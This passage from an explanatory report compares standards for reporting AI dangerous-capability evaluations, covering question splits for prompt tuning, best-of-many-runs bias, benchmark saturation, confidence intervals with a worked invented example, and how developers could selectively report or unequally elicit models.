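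The guide's most detailed rules concern tuning. An evaluator should divide the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring the model's behavior, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The Network calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly whatever the prompt, an evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports only the best score will report about 59% on average.

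Dividing the questions reduces this bias but makes the final score less precise. If only 25 of the 100 questions remain for the final test, the standard error doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. For example, an evaluator with 10,000 questions does not need 7,000 of them to choose a prompt.

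The Network also recommends the following:

- running several trials per question, and stating both their number and how the evaluator combined them (for example as an average or as pass@k)
- reporting a standard error or confidence interval
- recording which settings the evaluator tried and discarded, and why
- checking whether a benchmark is saturated before using it on a leading model
- choosing statistics that suit the purpose, such as the worst case for a risk assessment

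According to the guide, evaluators should always grade different models in the same way, but they may prompt each model differently if they want to know its full ability. A prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model can do.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out duties for developers, including evaluating their models. According to the Network, an appendix of the code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are correct for the test itself, which is not the case if many of the official answers are wrong. External validity means that the results also hold under real conditions. A score lacks reproducibility if it is the best of ten runs and the report doesn't disclose this.

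### Equal tuning and benchmark retirement

The COSEAL network's December 2025 guidelines for research on choosing and configuring algorithms, *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, recommend giving every method in a comparison the same tuning budget. They also recommend giving the baseline as much attention as the new method and identifying how much each new component contributes. For methods that search for good settings, they suggest a comparison with random search that has two, four or ten times the resources. If random search does equally well with twice the resources, users have little need for the new method when they can double their computing resources.

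The COSEAL guidelines also recommend benchmarks with a mix of difficulties, since a set of only very easy and very hard tasks may not reveal differences between methods. The number of tasks and repetitions should depend on the planned statistical analysis. When resources are limited, running more repetitions means testing fewer tasks, which is a poor trade if researchers want to know whether a method works in general.

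Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark creators to set rules at the start for revising, expanding or retiring a benchmark once the leading models are statistically indistinguishable. Creators could use larger or harder test sets, replace questions regularly, or rotate hidden subsets. Leaderboards should show confidence intervals and the spread among the top models, so that readers do not mistake a tiny gain for progress.

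They do not set a numerical limit for retirement. Their saturation index would be a natural basis for one, but changing one of its settings moved most benchmarks to a different level, so creators would have to fix the formula in advance as well as the limit.

It would be better to replace a rule-out test, or at least stop using it to rule out the capability, when the first model exceeds the threshold. Waiting for the best models to tie would be too late. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, could no longer rule out the capability even while its scores still separated models. Evaluators could keep running such a test to track progress.

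### Which distortion the standards cover least

The table compares what the proposals recommend for each of the three distortions:

| Proposal | Score ceilings | Best of many runs | Unequal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | no rule | standard errors, but no rule on selection | no rule |
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | score range that would rule out a capability | number of runs, uncertainty, usually mean and maximum | elicitation of the tested model |
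| The Network | check for saturation and suitable difficulty | several trials, with their number and how they are combined | separate tuning questions, record of discarded settings |
| COSEAL guidelines | mix of difficulties | enough repetitions for the planned analysis | equal tuning budgets |
| Akhtar and colleagues | rules for revising or retiring a benchmark | confidence intervals on leaderboards | no rule |

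The EU code has no row because validity and reproducibility are relevant to all three distortions.

Unequal tuning is the problem these standards cover least. Only the COSEAL guidelines require equal budgets, and they were not written for safety tests. Reports that follow STREAM or the Network's guide would show how much effort an evaluator put into the model under test, but not whether an earlier model received the same effort. This gap matters when a developer argues that a new model is safe because it is no more capable than an older one. If the developer spent two months eliciting the older model's abilities and two days on the new one's, the new model could look weaker than it is.

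An evaluator could put equal effort into each model without using the same prompt for all of them. For example, trying twenty prompts on each model and keeping the best for each would satisfy both the COSEAL rule and the Network's aim of drawing out what each model can do.

The rules on ceilings also don't call for an estimate of the highest score a model could legitimately reach. Such an estimate would have changed how readers understood the plateau on SWE-bench Verified and the unsolved problems in FrontierMath.

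### A model report for an invented test

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can find and correct errors in laboratory instructions. A short report could look like this, using only information that STREAM or the Network's guide asks for:

| Field | Entry | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat | Solving laboratory problems for someone with basic science training | STREAM |
| Rule-out range | Average below 40%, chosen before the test | STREAM |
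| Questions | 200 with short answers; two outside biologists checked the answer key | STREAM |
| Division of questions | 4 for exploration, 140 for tuning, 56 for the final score | Network |
| Model version | Released model without refusal training or content filter | both |
| Elicitation | Step-by-step prompt, no tools, at most 50,000 tokens, temperature 1 | STREAM |
| Settings tried | 12 prompts; 11 discarded after lower scores on the tuning questions | Network |
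| Runs | 10 on each of the 56 questions | both |
| Average score | 33% (95% confidence interval 23% to 44%) | both |
| Best run | 39% | STREAM |
| Questions solved at least once | 54% | Network |
| Alternative condition | 36% with web search (25% to 47%) | STREAM |
| Human comparison | 20 science students averaged 40% | STREAM |
| Saturation | Five earlier models scored 8% to 29%, so the test still separates models | Network |
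| Conclusion | The test does not rule out the capability | STREAM |
| What would change it | A confidence interval entirely below 40% on new questions | STREAM |

The average and the best run are both below 40%, so a report with only these two figures would suggest that the model lacks the capability. But the confidence interval extends to 44%, because 56 questions are a small sample of the laboratory problems someone could ask about.

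The evaluator could have calculated a much narrower interval from the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of 3.5 points in this example. Ten runs give a standard error of 1.1 points and an interval of about 31% to 35%, which is entirely below the threshold. That interval shows how the average would vary if the evaluator repeated the same 56 questions. The wider interval also accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, so it is the right one for a claim about the model's general ability.

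STREAM lets evaluators choose an appropriate measure of uncertainty, so a report could comply with an interval that covers only the variation between runs. The standard's own example is unclear about what its interval covers. It gives a mean of 47.3%, a standard deviation of 8.2 points and ten runs, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Calculating 47.3 ± 1.96 × 8.2/√10 gives almost the same interval, so it seems to reflect only the variation between runs. A stricter rule would require evaluators to state whether the interval covers variation between runs, between questions or both.

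The report also has no field for the tuning of the five earlier models. If the evaluator tested them with a single prompt, the rise from 29% to 33% could come entirely from trying 12 prompts on the new model.

### Are repeated runs worth the cost?

An outside evaluator may not be able to afford ten runs of a long test. Whether more runs are worthwhile depends on what they are for. If the evaluator wants a precise average, the standard error is

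SE = √((B + W/k) / n),

where n is the number of questions, k is the number of attempts at each, B is the variance between the questions' true success rates and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. The invented test has B = 0.153 and W = 0.068:

| Design | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 questions, 1 attempt each | 56 | 6.3 points |
| 56 questions, 10 attempts each | 560 | 5.3 points |
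| 560 questions, 1 attempt each | 560 | 2.0 points |

Running ten times as many attempts on the same questions makes the average score only slightly more precise, while using those attempts on new questions cuts the standard error by more than two thirds. New questions also cost money, especially if experts have to write them, but an evaluator who uses only part of a large benchmark can add more of its questions without paying more per attempt.

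An evaluator can estimate B and W from a small trial. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, gives a more elaborate statistical method for this, which separates the sources of variation and estimates the difficulty of each question. NIST tested the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

Evaluators still need repeated attempts to find rare failures or estimate an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. In the invented test, a single run would have produced a score of about 33% and would not have shown that the model could solve more than half of the questions within ten attempts.

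McCaslin and colleagues respond to concerns about cost by asking mainly for information that a careful evaluator already has. An evaluator who did one run can say so in a few words. This doesn't show readers how much results vary between runs, but it keeps them from mistaking the score for an average of ten runs. The Network advises starting with a small trial, but considers it unresolved what evaluators with little money should prioritize.

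### Hazardous and commercial secrets

Some details of a biological test could help an attacker, and a developer may want to keep its elicitation methods from competitors. STREAM therefore lets developers leave out sensitive information without losing points if they share it with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Developers can also black out parts of a sample question.

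Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already published redacted questions in 2024. They also argue that releasing one question carries much less risk of models learning the test than releasing all of them. Neither argument applies to the number of runs, the confidence interval or the number of discarded prompts. These figures are hard to misuse, so the need for secrecy is a weak reason to omit them.

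Giving details to an independent body works only if that body has the time and expertise to check them. Readers learn little from a statement that elicitation was thorough unless it includes what the body examined.

### Complying without being candid

A developer could fill in every field of a reporting form and still mislead readers. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask who wrote the test questions and whether someone independently checked the answer key, rather than how the developer built the test.

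Several STREAM criteria give full credit for explaining why the developer did not do something. A report can earn the point for alternative test conditions by explaining why the developer tested none, and the point for checking an automatic grader by explaining why the developer did not check it. This is reasonable for a standard that covers only reporting, but it means a weak evaluation can get a high STREAM score. Ranking developers by total score would therefore reward good explanations as much as good tests.

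A report's specific disclosures are more useful than its total score for disclosure. A report may earn full marks for disclosing that the evaluator tried one prompt, did one run and chose the threshold after seeing the result, but those facts give readers good reason to doubt a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

An evaluator could also do twenty runs, report the ten that look best and state that there were ten. Readers could not detect this from the published report. McCaslin and colleagues mention cases from other industries in which companies manipulated or withheld safety evidence, including Volkswagen's emissions tests and Merck's data on the painkiller Vioxx.

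Complete records make such selection harder to hide. The Network wants evaluators to keep the full logs of every run, label each run as debugging, development or final testing, and record the model version, settings and code. An auditor with these logs could count the runs and look for final tests missing from the report. Because the developer would still control the logs, an auditor who could also check computing bills or the model's usage records would be harder to deceive.

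To preregister an evaluation, the evaluator writes down the number of runs, the statistic and the threshold before testing the model, and gives the plan to someone else. The Network considers this best practice, and STREAM covers whether developers preregistered the results that would have changed their conclusions. Depositing the plan with an outsider stops the evaluator from quietly changing the threshold, but not from doing secret practice runs first.

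Rerunning part of the test is a more direct check. An outside evaluator could draw 20 questions at random from a secret test and give them to the same model with the reported settings. The standard error with 20 questions is about 10 points, so if the developer claims an average of 33%, a score of 80% would be strong evidence that something is wrong, but a score of 45% would not. A small sample can therefore catch large misstatements, but catching small ones would require almost as many questions as the original test.

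Outside review can also correct honest mistakes. For example, METR found a miscounted answer in Anthropic's employee survey on Claude Opus 4.6. Readers of the system card could not have found the error, even if Anthropic had filled in a reporting template carefully.
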